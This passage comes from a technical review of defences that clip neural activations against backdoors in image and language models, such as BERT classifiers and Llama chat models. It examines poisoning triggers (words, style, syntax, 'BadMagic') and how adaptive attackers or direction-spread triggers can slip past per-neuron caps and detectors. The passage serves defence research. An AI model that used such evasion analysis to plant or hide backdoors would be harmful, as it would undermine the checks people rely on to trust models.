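Text is an obstacle for MMAC and the MM-BD detector, which both search for inputs with large margins. Wang and colleagues doubted that gradient search would work well on text and suggested alternatives such as genetic algorithms, which try many changes and keep the best. The difficulty seems to come from text being discrete, because their detector worked on recordings of spoken commands, where a search can adjust the sound wave gradually. It found all ten backdoored models and raised no false alarms on ten clean ones. MM-BM avoids the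 problem because it applies gradient descent only to its caps, not to the inputs.

The base version of BERT has 12 blocks, each of which outputs 768 numbers per token. At the end of each block, layer normalisation shifts and rescales these numbers to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then multiplies each by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. The outputs can therefore be negative as well as positive, unlike those of a ReLU.

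Normalisation makes the 768 numbers add up to zero before the learned factors and constants are applied, so a trigger that raises some of them must lower others by the same total. Upper limits alone would miss these decreases. Normalisation also prevents any single number from exceeding the square root of 767, or about 27.7, at this stage.

Text triggers come in several forms, and Yi and colleagues tested four:

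- A word trigger is a rare token, such as "cf", inserted into the text.
- A sentence trigger is a fixed sentence, such as "I watch this 3D movie".
- A style trigger is a manner of writing. The attacker uses a language model to rewrite the text in the style of the Bible.
- A syntax trigger is a sentence structure. A paraphrasing model recasts the text as a subordinate clause followed by a comma, a subject and a verb, so that "the plot is thin" might become "when you think about it, the plot is thin".

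*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) calls the last two stealthy because they are meant to preserve the text's meaning and contain no suspicious word. Some older defences try to delete the trigger. ONION, for example, removes words that make a sentence less predictable to a language model. This can remove "cf", but a sentence written in biblical style has no separate trigger to delete. Yi and colleagues therefore work on activations, which can reflect style and syntax as well as individual words.

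### From a cap to an interval

BadActs clips each activation a to an interval between a lower limit v and an upper limit u, as MMAC did for leaky ReLUs. It chooses the limits by solving

minimise the total width of the intervals from v to u

subject to: the clipped network classifies at least a set share of the clean set correctly

Without the accuracy floor, the best solution would set each neuron's lower and upper limits to the same value. Every neuron would then output a constant, and the network would give the same answer to every text.

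Gradient descent minimizes the same smoother loss as in MM-BM, except that λ multiplies the total width of the intervals instead of the size of the caps. The two methods compare as follows.

| | MM-BM | BadActs |
|---|---|---|
| Limits to learn | a cap z | a lower limit v and an upper limit u |
| Clipped activation | min(a, z) | max(min(a, u), v) |
| Quantity to minimise | size of the caps | width of the intervals |
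| Accuracy condition | floor on clean accuracy | floor on clean accuracy |
| First term of the loss | change in clean logits | change in clean logits |
| Inputs clipped | all | those the detector flags |

Penalising the interval's width rather than the cap's size matters for neurons with negative activations. Suppose a neuron's clean activations lie between −4 and −2. MM-BM's penalty would push the cap towards 0, where its size is smallest, and leave it there, 2 above the highest clean activation. A penalty on width does not depend on how close the limits are to 0. It would pull both limits inwards until they started to clip clean activations and change the logits, leaving an interval slightly narrower than −4 to −2.

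If a trigger moves the same neuron to −9, the activation becomes large and negative, and no cap would affect it. If a trigger moves it to 0, the activation becomes smaller in absolute size but is still abnormal for this neuron. BadActs would bring both values back to the nearest edge of the interval.

Lowering a neuron's activation can help the attacker as much as raising it. If a neuron's weight to the target logit is 0.5 less than its weight to the source logit, a fall of 20 in its activation raises the target logit by 10 relative to the source logit. A BERT neuron's activation can fall further than a ReLU neuron's.

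With both limits, the defence still assumes that the trigger moves some neurons outside their clean range, and that clipping them back into it stops the model from predicting the target class. Like upper limits alone, the intervals do not stop a trigger that combines moderate changes within each neuron's range.

### Counting displaced neurons

Tight intervals change some activations on clean text, so clipping every input would cost accuracy. BadActs therefore checks each input first. It records the mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i of each neuron on the clean set, and scores an input x by

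score(x) = share of neurons i for which |a_i(x) − μ_i| ≤ 3σ_i

A low score means that an unusually large share of neurons are far from their clean means. The defence treats inputs with low scores as triggered and clips their activations, but leaves the network's answers on other inputs unchanged. Unlike MMDF's check, this detector needs only the original activations.

The score is the number of neurons outside their limits, regardless of how far outside they are. In a network with 10,000 neurons whose clean activations are normally distributed, about 27 will be more than three standard deviations from their means on a typical clean input. If the neurons varied independently, a defender willing to flag 5% of clean inputs would set the threshold at roughly 36. A trigger that sent five more neurons to enormous values would usually go undetected, while one that pushed 100 more just past the limit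 would be well above the threshold. Real neurons vary together, which spreads the clean counts more widely and makes small groups harder to detect.

The detector in BadActs works best when the trigger displaces many neurons. This is nearly the reverse of the situation that caps were meant for and handle best, in which a few neurons take extreme values. BadActs clips only the inputs that the detector flags, so the defence works only if both steps succeed.

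### Results on BERT

Yi and colleagues trained backdoored BERT-base classifiers on four datasets, including SST-2 (sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative), HSOL (posts labelled for hate speech) and AG News (news items sorted into four topics). They used four triggers per dataset, for a total of 16 attacks. The attacker poisoned 20% of the training texts, a far larger share than many image attacks need.

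*BadActs* reports an average ASR of 23.9%, clean accuracy of 93.1% and poisoned-sample accuracy of 73.7% across the 16 attacks. The detector's average AUROC was 95.8%. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen triggered input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.

The ASR is much higher than the 3.2% that UNIT averaged on images, but the triggers, models and tasks all differ. Results also varied widely between triggers. The ASR fell to 7.9% for the word trigger on AG News but was still 57.7% for the style trigger on SST-2.

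The results row for the syntax trigger on SST-2 contains a misprint, listing both the ASR and the poisoned-sample accuracy as 51.21%. The two figures must add up to 100%, because SST-2 has only two classes and any triggered text not assigned to the target class receives its true label. The correct ASR is 48.79%, which gives the printed average of 23.90%; an ASR of 51.21% would give 24.05%. The syntax trigger therefore still succeeded almost half the time.

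Yi and colleagues reply that rewriting a text can change its true label. A paraphrasing model may turn a mildly negative review into one that reads as positive. "Positive" would then be the right answer, but it still counts as a success for the attacker. This objection does not apply to inserting "cf", which leaves the rest of the review unchanged.

The results without an attack allow a rough check, because a model with no backdoor should also give the changed label. Label changes caused by rewriting account for most of the remaining ASR of the syntax trigger on HSOL, but only about a third of that of the style trigger on SST-2, which leaves nearly 40 percentage points unexplained. The reply is fair for some of the attacks, but BadActs also failed to stop a large part of the style backdoor.

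Other defences also have trouble with these triggers. Chapagain and colleagues tested ten ways of retraining or pruning a backdoored BERT on SST-2, and the model still classified between 28% and 49% of negative sentences as positive under the style and syntax attacks. The attacks may also have changed the meaning of some of those sentences, which would limit how far any defence could lower the figure while still classifying sentences correctly.

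### Later tests on SST-2

At least two papers from other groups have used BadActs as a baseline. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested it on BERT-base with 20% poisoning on SST-2, HSOL and AG News. *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested BadActs clipping on BERT-base at the same poisoning rate, but only on SST-2. It also tested the BadActs detector separately, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean inputs. The table gives their figures for BERT and SST-2 in per cent.

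| Trigger | Triggered inputs missed by the detector (Hu) | ASR after BadActs (Hu) | ASR after BadActs (Zhang) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 0.3 | 37.8 | 18.4 |
| Sentence | 0.0 | 53.9 | 50.6 |
| Style | 60.2 | 45.6 | 56.8 |
| Syntax | 91.7 | 42.1 | 82.3 |

Zhang and colleagues came close to the original SST-2 results for the word and style triggers. Without a defence, their style attack succeeded only 70.1% of the time, so BadActs lowered its success rate by 13 points. For the syntax trigger, they found a much higher attack success rate than in the original results.

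Clean accuracy on SST-2 differs sharply between the two reruns. Zhang and colleagues report 88% to 90%, about two points below the undefended models, while Hu and colleagues report only 71% to 82%. Hu and colleagues treat detection and clipping as separate tasks, so a likely explanation is that they clipped every input instead of only the flagged ones. If so, clipping everything lowers accuracy on clean text by ten points or more, and the detector prevents most of that loss.

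That reading also fits the ASR figures. The detector missed nearly all the syntax triggers, and Zhang and colleagues' ASR exceeds Hu and colleagues' by the most on those triggers. A defence that clips only flagged inputs would leave most of these attacks untouched. The comparison is loose because each group trained its own models, and Zhang and colleagues don't give their detection threshold.

The sentence trigger remained partly effective after clipping for a different reason. The detector caught every triggered input while flagging 6% of clean ones, so the trigger clearly moved activations out of their usual range. Yet both groups found that the attack still succeeded about half the time after clipping. Changed labels can't explain this, because adding "I watch this 3D movie" to a negative review doesn't make the review positive.

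In this case the first part of the restated premise holds and the second fails. This may be because clipping moves an activation only to the edge of its interval, not back to the value it would have had without the trigger. The interval has to be wide enough for clean texts of both classes. If many neurons end up at the edge that favours the target class, their combined effect may still outweigh that of the review's content.

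### Other datasets and larger models

On AG News, Zhang and colleagues' results contradict the original results. They found an ASR of 92.8% for the word trigger after applying BadActs, compared with 83.6% with no defence and 7.9% in Yi and colleagues' experiment. The two set-ups must have differed in some way. Zhang and colleagues' defender has the poisoned training set, and they do not state which texts they used to fit the limits. If those texts included triggered ones, the intervals would have widened to include the activations that the trigger causes. This is only a guess, and it would not explain why the same procedure left an ASR of 0.3% for the word trigger on HSOL.

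Over all 12 attacks, they report an average ASR of 51.1% with BadActs, down from 93.3%, and an average clean accuracy of 89.9%, down from 91.9%. The averages by trigger keep the original order in part:

| Trigger | Average ASR after BadActs (%) | Average ASR after ONION (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 37.2 | 11.6 |
| Sentence | 46.8 | 87.5 |
| Style | 60.5 | 81.5 |
| Syntax | 59.8 | 93.8 |

Even in this unfavourable rerun, BadActs did better than deleting suspicious words against every trigger except the single word, which supports Yi and colleagues' case for working on activations. Two defences that retrain the model did better still. MuScleLoRA, which steers training towards patterns typical of clean data, left an average ASR of 28.0%. Zhang and colleagues' method left 14.3%. It uses a large language model to guess the trigger, then trains the classifier to give the right label when the guessed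 trigger is present. BadActs doesn't require changing the model's weights, as both of these defences do, or using the poisoned training data, as Zhang and colleagues' method does.

Hu and colleagues' method also changes the model. It trains a small set of added weights so that the network's outputs on flagged inputs move away from its original ones, while its outputs on clean inputs stay correct. On BERT and SST-2 this left an ASR of 5.8% for the style trigger and 5.5% for the syntax trigger. With only two classes, moving away from the target label means moving to the other one, whatever the rewritten sentence now means. An ASR below that of an unattacked model may therefore partly reflect this training rather than better classification of the text, so these low figures do not necessarily refute the reply about changed labels.

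Neither group applied the limits to a larger model, but Hu and colleagues tested the detector on three other models: BART, which combines an encoder like BERT's with a text generator, and two generative language models with about three billion parameters each, from the LLaMA and Qwen families. Across all four models, three datasets and four triggers, the detector's average AUROC was 94.6%, close to the original 95.8%. But at the chosen threshold it missed 32.5% of triggered inputs on average, and 52.7% on SST-2.

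Which triggers the defence missed depended on the model. On SST-2, it caught almost every word trigger in BERT but missed between 81% and 83% of them in BART, LLaMA and Qwen. With the style trigger, however, it missed 60.2% in BERT, 9.3% in LLaMA and almost none in BART and Qwen. A defender who tested only on BERT could not assume that a conspicuous-looking trigger would be easy to detect in other models.

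A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many triggered inputs, because AUROC averages over every possible threshold. For the word trigger in BART, the AUROC was 94.6%, yet the detector missed 80.9% of triggered inputs while flagging 4.6% of clean ones. These figures imply that most of the triggered inputs lay just short of the threshold. At a threshold that flagged 10% of clean inputs, the detector would have missed at most about 30% of triggered ones. Performance therefore depends heavily on the threshold, which the defender has to choose without any triggered examples.

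Part of the difficulty may be that BadActs counts neurons in every layer. Hu and colleagues compared different sets of layers for their own detector, which measures an input's distance from the clean average in each layer. On BERT with the syntax trigger, the detector's AUROC was 52.9%, barely above chance, with the first half of the layers, 83.6% with the second half, and 76.5% with all of them. If the early layers carry as little information about syntax in the BadActs score, the thousands of neurons they add to the count contribute mostly noise. The detector's AUROC rose to 90.3% when Hu and colleagues used the three layers that best separated the ordinary classes and added a measure of how activations change between layers, but it still missed 44% of the syntax triggers at its chosen threshold.

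## How clipping fares against attackers who know about it

Most of the attackers so far had no reason to keep activations small. They poisoned some training data, and the network learned whatever response to the trigger fitted the labels. Large activations might therefore be a by-product of ordinary poisoning rather than something a backdoor needs. Trigger B in the three-neuron example works even though both neurons it raises stay below their caps, so a backdoor can in principle do without large activations. The practical questions are whether training can produce such a backdoor in a real network and how much clean accuracy the attacker would lose.

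The papers that introduced MMAC, UNIT and BadActs each include an adaptive attack, one built with knowledge of the defence. In all three, the attacker trains the network with a penalty that discourages the kind of activation the defence acts on. Someone who only adds poisoned images to a public dataset can't do this, but a supplier of finished models can, and UNIT and BadActs are explicitly meant for people who receive models from such a supplier.

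### A penalty for exceeding the caps

Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the training, knows how MMAC and MMDF work, and has the defender's clean set, so the attacker can estimate the caps in advance. The penalty applies only to triggered activations that exceed those caps, however much the trigger has changed the activations below them. Because the caps depend on the weights, the attacker re-estimates them as training proceeds.

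The experiment used a ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 and a 3 × 3 patch. Without a defence, the attack always succeeded. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Strength of the penalty | Clean accuracy, no defence | ASR under MMAC | ASR under MMDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 90.0 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Second | 88.7 | 15.8 | 0.3 |
| Third | 82.3 | 39.4 | 5.6 |
| Strongest | 77.8 | 53.1 | 2.3 |

Against MMAC, the attacker went from failing almost every time to succeeding more than half the time. Wang and colleagues stress that the attack also lowered clean accuracy by over 12 points, and note that unusually low accuracy normally counts as a sign that a backdoor attack has failed. They conclude that their method is strongly robust.

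That is too generous for MMAC alone. In the second row, one triggered image in six got through, about seven times the rate for an ordinary patch, and clean accuracy was only three points below the 91.6% of ordinary patch-backdoored classifiers. A user with no clean network for comparison might not notice the difference. Whether that success rate is enough depends on what the attacker wants, but an attacker who can keep submitting new images doesn't need a high one.

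The defence does much better in the MMDF column. MMDF flags an input when the caps noticeably reduce the winning class's margin, and it then rules that class out. The undefended network assigned every triggered image to the target class, so the ASR under MMDF is the share of triggered images that the check missed. With the strongest penalty it missed 2.3%, so the caps substantially changed the margin on nearly 98% of triggered images. Some activations on those images must have exceeded the caps, because otherwise the clipped and unclipped networks would have given identical outputs and the check would not have flagged them.

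So this attacker never eliminated the excess activation, which was the purpose of the penalty. The experiment can't show whether a patch backdoor needs some excess activation or this training procedure just failed to remove it. Each setting also has only one reported figure, with no indication of the spread, so the fall from 5.6% to 2.3% in the last column may be noise.

### Penalties on distance

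Cheng and colleagues tested UNIT against an attacker who trained the network with a different penalty, which reduced the average squared distance between its activations on clean images and on the same images with a patch trigger. They tried four strengths and a control without the penalty. From the control to the strongest setting, the distance fell from 0.1108 to 0.0015, while the undefended network's clean accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 93.4%. The attack success rate under UNIT stayed near 1% throughout.

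They explain that the triggered activations were still slightly higher than the clean ones and that UNIT could clip the difference. This explanation may well be right, but the 74-fold fall in average distance is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons.

The average squared distance includes many neurons that the trigger hardly affects. If the first layer's filters are 3 × 3, a 3 × 3 patch can change at most 25 of the 1,024 positions in each first-layer map, and the other 999 contribute zero to the average whatever the attacker does. In a layer of 65,536 neurons, an average squared distance of 0.0015 could mean that about 100 neurons are off by 1 each, or that a single neuron is off by almost 10.

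The distance can also shrink without making a cap less effective. Suppose a ReLU neuron never exceeds 4 on clean images and reaches 12 with the trigger. Dividing its incoming weights and bias by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the network's outputs, but the neuron's clean maximum is now 0.4 and it reaches 1.2 with the trigger. The squared distance has fallen by a factor of 100, but the triggered value is still three times the clean maximum, so a cap at that maximum works as well as before. Cheng and colleagues don't report whether clean activations shrank along with the distance.

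They come close to making this criticism themselves when they argue elsewhere in the paper that advanced attacks, including their own adaptive ones, blur the difference between clean and triggered images across a whole layer but leave it visible in individual neurons. If so, a penalty averaged over the layers is a weak test of a defence that works neuron by neuron.

UNIT's other two adaptive attacks do not penalise activations. In one, the attacker trains the network to respond to the trigger only on images from a single victim class. Cheng and colleagues expected this to make the backdoor rely more on ordinary features. UNIT reduced the ASR from about 98% to between 0% and 4.4% across the five class pairs tested. In the other, the network learns to respond to a picture of a yellow flower but not to noisy versions of it, which should make it rely more on the flower's overall appearance. The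 ASR under UNIT was again about 1%. Both results are reassuring about patch triggers, but neither attack was designed to keep activations under a cap.

The test in *BadActs* resembles UNIT's first test. The penalty is the distance between triggered and clean activations, summed over all neurons at the outputs of BERT's blocks. Yi and colleagues gave it a large weight and applied it to all four kinds of trigger on the SST-2 film review dataset. The table gives percentages after clipping.

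| Trigger | Poisoned-sample accuracy, ordinary attack | Poisoned-sample accuracy, adaptive attack | Clean accuracy, ordinary attack | Clean accuracy, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 81.1 | 75.0 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| Sentence | 68.8 | 67.3 | 83.3 | 83.5 |
| Style | 46.3 | 38.4 | 83.8 | 82.8 |
| Syntax | 57.2 | 43.6 | 81.9 | 77.3 |

Yi and colleagues call the drop moderate. It is negligible for the sentence trigger, at 1.4 points, but 13.6 points for the syntax trigger. Because SST-2 has only two classes, the attack success rate for the syntax trigger rose by the same amount, from 43% to 56%.

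The attacker's penalty greatly reduced the overall distance between triggered and clean activations, but in certain neurons the triggered activations were still far from the clean distribution. The BadActs paper infers that a backdoor's activations are hard to bring back to normal in every neuron at once, and that this makes the defence hard to bypass.

Yi and colleagues don't report the adaptive models' accuracy without the defence, so we don't know how much accuracy the attacker gives up to evade it. Their figures for the ordinary attacks match their results for clipping every input, so the test evidently left out the detector. Because the detector only counts displaced neurons, a penalty that returns most neurons to normal but leaves a few extreme could weaken the detector more than it weakens the clipping.

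### Why the penalties are not equivalent

The three penalties encourage different behaviour. In the earlier calculation, a trigger could shift the logits by the same amount by raising one neuron by 20 or a hundred neurons by 0.2 each. If every neuron is at 1 on the clean image and has a cap of 4, the penalties before averaging are as follows.

| Penalty | One neuron rises by 20 | A hundred neurons rise by 0.2 |
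|---|---|---|
| Excess over the caps (MMAC's test) | 17 | 0 |
| Squared distance (UNIT's test) | 400 | 4 |
| Plain distance (BadActs' test) | 20 | 20 |

An attacker can reduce the first penalty to zero and keep the backdoor fully intact. They cannot do this with the other two penalties when each triggered input is compared with its own clean version, because a network with the same activations on both inputs would give both the same answer. In those tests, an attacker who lowers the penalty to evade the defence also works against their own backdoor.

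Penalising plain distance also doesn't favour spreading the trigger's effect across neurons. If one neuron has a larger weight than the rest, moving that neuron alone produces the effect with the smallest penalty. A few neurons far outside the clean range are therefore roughly what this penalty should produce, so finding them is weak evidence that a backdoor needs them. UNIT's squared distance does favour spreading, so its result is somewhat stronger evidence, though the rescaling problem still applies.

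The papers that introduced UNIT and BadActs did not test them against the penalty that weakened MMAC, so the 1% and the 53% do not show that UNIT is the more robust method. UNIT might still do better under the same penalty, since it caps every layer and can set a separate limit for each position. The kind of test has not changed much since. Hu and colleagues evaluated their 2025 text defence against a penalty on the summed distance between triggered and clean representations in all layers. However, they chose clean texts that really belong to the target class. A triggered text can resemble those without losing the backdoor, so the penalty no longer conflicts with the attack.

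### Does evasion have to cost accuracy?

Defenders reply to the MMAC result that an attacker can evade the caps only by damaging the model. Evasion did damage the model in the experiment with the patch, but one training procedure can only give an upper limit on the damage required, so a more skilful attacker might evade the caps with less damage.

Some attacks that were not designed to evade clipping already survive it with little loss of clean accuracy. The chessboard trigger with a single source class had an ASR of 58% under MMAC, higher than the adaptive patch attack ever reached. Before clipping, the backdoored classifiers had a clean accuracy of 91.2%, compared with 91.4% for unattacked ones. On German traffic signs, the chessboard classifiers were as accurate as the clean ones, at about 95%, and the attack still worked on about a fifth of triggered images after clipping. On CIFAR-100,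 the chessboard trigger lowered accuracy by two points, while the ordinary patch lowered it by more than one.

UNIT reports similar cases. COMBAT, a clean-label attack that kept nearly half its success under UNIT, left the undefended network with 94.0% clean accuracy. Adap-Blend left it with 94.2%, and the ordinary patch with 94.8%. None of these attacks imposed a penalty like the one in Wang and colleagues' test, and none reduced accuracy by close to 12 points.

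Evasion therefore seems to have been hard in the MMAC test because the network's early response to a patch is concentrated in a few positions, and the attacker has to train against that. The response to the chessboard is spread out from the start. This explanation is untested, and the chessboard is a poor guide to MMDF, which mostly stopped the single-source version. But the evidence that evasion is hard comes from one dataset, one architecture and one trigger, and the defence papers' own tables contain examples of easier evasion.

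The defender moves last, because they choose their limits after receiving the model. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) shows how much this can matter for a different type of defence, one that removes suspicious directions from the weights of a model that describes images. At the default threshold, an attacker who knew about the defence kept the ASR above 91%. A stricter threshold cut the ASR to 0%, and the descriptions were about as good as the undefended model's.

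Stricter caps cut further into the range that clean inputs use, so clipping has less room to tighten. When Cheng and colleagues let UNIT lose 10 points of accuracy instead of 2 on a network with the trojaning attack, clean accuracy dropped from 92.4% to 84.2%, while the attack success rate only fell from 2.2% to 1.1%. UNIT had already nearly stopped that attack, so there was little left to gain. None of the three clipping papers reports whether tighter limits would have stopped its adaptive attacks.

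### The traces that existing attacks leave

Even if large activations are only a by-product of backdoors, they may be a very common one. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Koffas and colleagues (2025) tested 12 attacks against 17 defences. Many of the attacks were meant to be stealthy, either because the trigger is hard to see or because the network represents triggered and clean images similarly. On CIFAR-10, each attack failed against at least one defence that prunes or fine-tunes the network.

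To find out why, they measured the trigger-activated change, which is how far, on average, adding the trigger moves each channel's activation. In the backdoored networks, this value was far higher for a few channels than for the rest. They then removed every channel above a threshold. For each of the ten attacks tested, some threshold gave a low ASR and high clean accuracy. The neurons that the backdoor depended on could evidently still be found when an attack hid its trigger from human inspectors or from defences that compare whole representations.

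Each backdoor left a trace, but practical pruning methods, which have to find it without knowing the trigger, were much less reliable. Pruning by channel Lipschitz constants cut WaNet's success rate to 2.1% but left the patch attack at 49% and Adap-Blend at 99.6%. Another pruning method cut Adap-Blend to 1.6% but lowered clean accuracy by 14 points.

These attacks were mostly designed to defeat other kinds of defence, so they do not show that the trace is unavoidable. Xu, Koffas and colleagues also showed that an attacker who controls training can make the trace much less prominent while keeping accuracy on clean inputs close to normal on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

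None of the 17 defences clips activations, so the study does not directly measure how well clipping would work against any of these attacks. The trigger-activated change also does not show whether the trigger raises or lowers a channel's activation, so a cap would not necessarily restrain a channel with a large change.

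## Backdoors in transformers: a few extreme neurons or a direction spread over many

Most of the evidence for extreme backdoor neurons comes from convolutional networks, in which each filter produces its own channel. A transformer instead keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each block takes weighted sums of these numbers, uses them to compute an output and adds that output back to the list. A feature can therefore be a direction, meaning a pattern of changes across many neurons that a single weighted sum can detect, rather than a single neuron.

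### A box and a direction

Separate limits for each neuron confine a layer's activations to a box. With two neurons, the box is a rectangle. With 768, the number BERT-base has for each token, it has a pair of sides for every neuron. Each pair limits one neuron's activation, but the activations can still shift together inside the box.

Let u be a direction, written as 768 weights whose squares add up to 1. The projection of the activations onto u is

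p = u_1·a_1 + u_2·a_2 + … + u_768·a_768

Suppose the neurons vary independently around zero on clean inputs, each with a standard deviation of 1. The projection p onto u then also has a standard deviation of 1. A trigger that shifts the activations by 10 along u raises p by ten standard deviations, which the next layer can easily detect. If all 768 neurons share the shift equally, each moves by only 10/√768, or about 0.36.

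With caps at three standard deviations, about three of the 768 neurons exceed their caps on a triggered input, compared with one on a clean input. Clipping lowers p by about 0.04. The result changes if fewer neurons carry the same shift:

| Neurons sharing the shift | Rise in each neuron | Average projection left after capping at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 8.5 |
| 768 | 0.36 | 9.96 |

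In the middle row, the trigger pushes an average of ten neurons past their caps, so the first part of the large-activation premise holds. Most of the signal still survives clipping, because reducing an activation from 3.2 to a cap of 3 removes little of it.

Tighter caps don't help much against the evenly spread shift. Caps at one standard deviation would clip about 16% of clean activations and still leave a gap of 7.9 between clean and triggered projections. Clipping also narrows the spread of the clean projections, so the gap is about nine of their standard deviations. The evenly spread shift works like trigger B in the three-neuron example, but with 768 neurons instead of two.

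Real neurons are not independent. If clean inputs already vary a lot along u, a shift of 10 may be unremarkable, and if they barely vary along it, the shift stands out even more. Either way, the individual neurons can stay within their limits.

BadActs could still detect such a shift because its detector counts displaced neurons. If all 12 blocks of BERT-base carried the evenly spread shift, the number of neurons more than three standard deviations from their means would rise from about 25 on clean inputs to about 42. If the neurons were independent, the clean count would have a standard deviation of only 5. This may explain why the detector caught sentence triggers on BERT much more reliably than clipping stopped them.

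A defender who knew the direction could cap the projection instead. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* gives the operation, here with h for the list of activations and τ for the limit:

h ← h − max(0, p − τ)·u

Clipping can also cap an activation's component along a direction u at a threshold τ. With τ = 3, a shift of 10 along u, spread evenly over many neurons, would fall to 3. A per-neuron cap is the special case in which u has a 1 for one neuron and 0 for all the others. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) applies a directional cap to a language model's reasoning to discourage the model from gaming its score. Finding a suitable direction is harder than checking neurons one by one, because there are infinitely many directions.

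### One direction in a vision transformer

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, looked for such directions in ViT-B/16, which also has 768 numbers per token. They used publicly available backdoored models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with triggers that included patches, blended pictures and WaNet's warping. For each layer, they computed

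r = average over images of (activations with the trigger − activations without it)

They then tested whether r controls the backdoor. In the 33 models whose attack worked at least 90% of the time, adding r to every token of a clean image produced the target class in 93.7% of cases. Subtracting it from triggered images restored the true label in 53.8%.

They also edited the weights so that no block could write anything along r. If r̂ is r scaled to length 1, each matrix W that writes to the residual stream becomes

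W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

The edit cut the average ASR from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. Poisoned-sample accuracy rose from 2.1% to 64.7%. The edit failed against the blended trigger on CIFAR-100 but brought the ASR of every other attack below 5%. Computing r requires the trigger, so the edit isn't a practical defence.

This is strong evidence that one direction controls most of these backdoors, but it does not test the large-activation premise. Karayalçin and colleagues measured directions rather than the range of each neuron, and a change confined to one neuron is also a direction. Their edits could therefore work equally well in the first and last rows of the table above. Squaring the entries of r̂ would help distinguish these cases. If the direction were spread evenly over one token's 768 neurons, each would account for 0.13% of the total, whereas if it were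 concentrated, a few neurons would account for most of the total.

They do give a reason to expect some spreading across neurons. They consider a search for backdoor neurons less principled in transformers because features in the residual stream need not line up with individual neurons. This argument is based on the architecture, so the amount of spreading in a given backdoor still has to be measured.

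The signal also reaches some tokens before others. A vision transformer has an extra token that collects information from the whole image, which the model uses to produce its final answer. The signal from warping and other faint triggers reached this token in earlier layers than the signal from patches did. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that each part of the image can reveal a faint trigger on its own, whereas detecting a patch depends more on position. A patch may therefore produce a large change in a few tokens, even if that change involves many neurons.

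### Triggers that reuse a model's ordinary components

Text-generating models offer a different test, because a backdoor can trigger an ability the model already has. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon, a family of mainly English and French language models. Its developers planted harmless backdoors during pre-training. A sequence of three Latin words makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German.

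Lasnier and colleagues tested which attention heads, the parallel units that move information between tokens, carry the trigger's effect. They ran the model on text with a fake Latin trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They then repeated the procedure without triggers, comparing English contexts with contexts in other languages.

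The comparison used the ten most influential heads for each task. In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the trigger heads and the ordinary language heads had a Jaccard index (shared heads divided by distinct heads across both lists) between 0.18 and 0.43, so three to six of the ten heads were in both lists. By chance, the index would be below 0.01.

Lasnier and colleagues conclude that defences which look for unusual activations may miss such backdoors, since the trigger works through components the model normally uses. The risk is real, but overlap between heads does not establish it, because an ordinary head could still produce an abnormally large output when the trigger is present. Such a head would resemble UNIT's hybrid neurons, whose excess activation a cap can trim.

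They also compared the outputs of the most strongly shared head under the trigger and in ordinary text, and found cosine similarities from 0.13 to 0.80. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, so making an output ten times as long would not change the result. Because this study measured heads and the directions of their outputs, it doesn't test the premise either.

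The choice of clean text matters for this kind of backdoor. If a defender sets the limits using only English text, French activations may fall outside them, and clipping might stop the trigger by impairing the model's French. If the clean text includes French, the limits would have to allow the activations that the backdoor depends on. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports a related problem in the language model Qwen3-32B, where limits set on English text for one direction did not transfer to other languages.

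Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, used sparse autoencoders to examine the same triggers in the two smaller models. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. They looked for directions active at the end of the trigger but not on translation requests or ordinary text, then removed those directions from triggered prompts and added them to prompts without a trigger.

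Many directions in the outputs of attention layers and MLPs (the part of each block that processes tokens one at a time) identified the trigger almost perfectly, but removing them rarely stopped the model from switching language. Directions in the residual stream had much more influence. In the best results for the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model, removing the selected directions lowered the rate of switching by 79 percentage points, and adding one of them made the model continue 95% of untriggered prompts in French. The German trigger was about as easy to detect, but the switch to German was much harder to induce or suppress.

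These measurements are also of directions, which may involve few neurons or many. They are more relevant to the second part of the premise, that the excess activation causes the attack to succeed. If a component responds to the trigger but doesn't cause the attack, clipping it could remove an obvious abnormality and leave the backdoor working.

### Triggered prompts that come to resemble harmless ones

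In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors that make a chat model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. One trigger was the made-up word "BadMagic". They compared the model's internal activations on harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests containing the trigger.

In the first layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful requests looked much the same with and without the trigger. By layers 11 and 21, the triggered requests had moved towards the harmless ones. In layer 31, they were closer to harmless requests than to harmful ones, as measured by cosine similarity.

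If the trigger works by making a request's activations resemble those of a harmless request, clipping at limits estimated from harmless requests may have no effect. But two lists of activations can be similar overall even when one contains a few extreme values. For example, if a list contains 4,096 numbers, each 1 or −1, and four of the positive ones are raised to 6, the cosine similarity between the old and new lists is still about 0.99.

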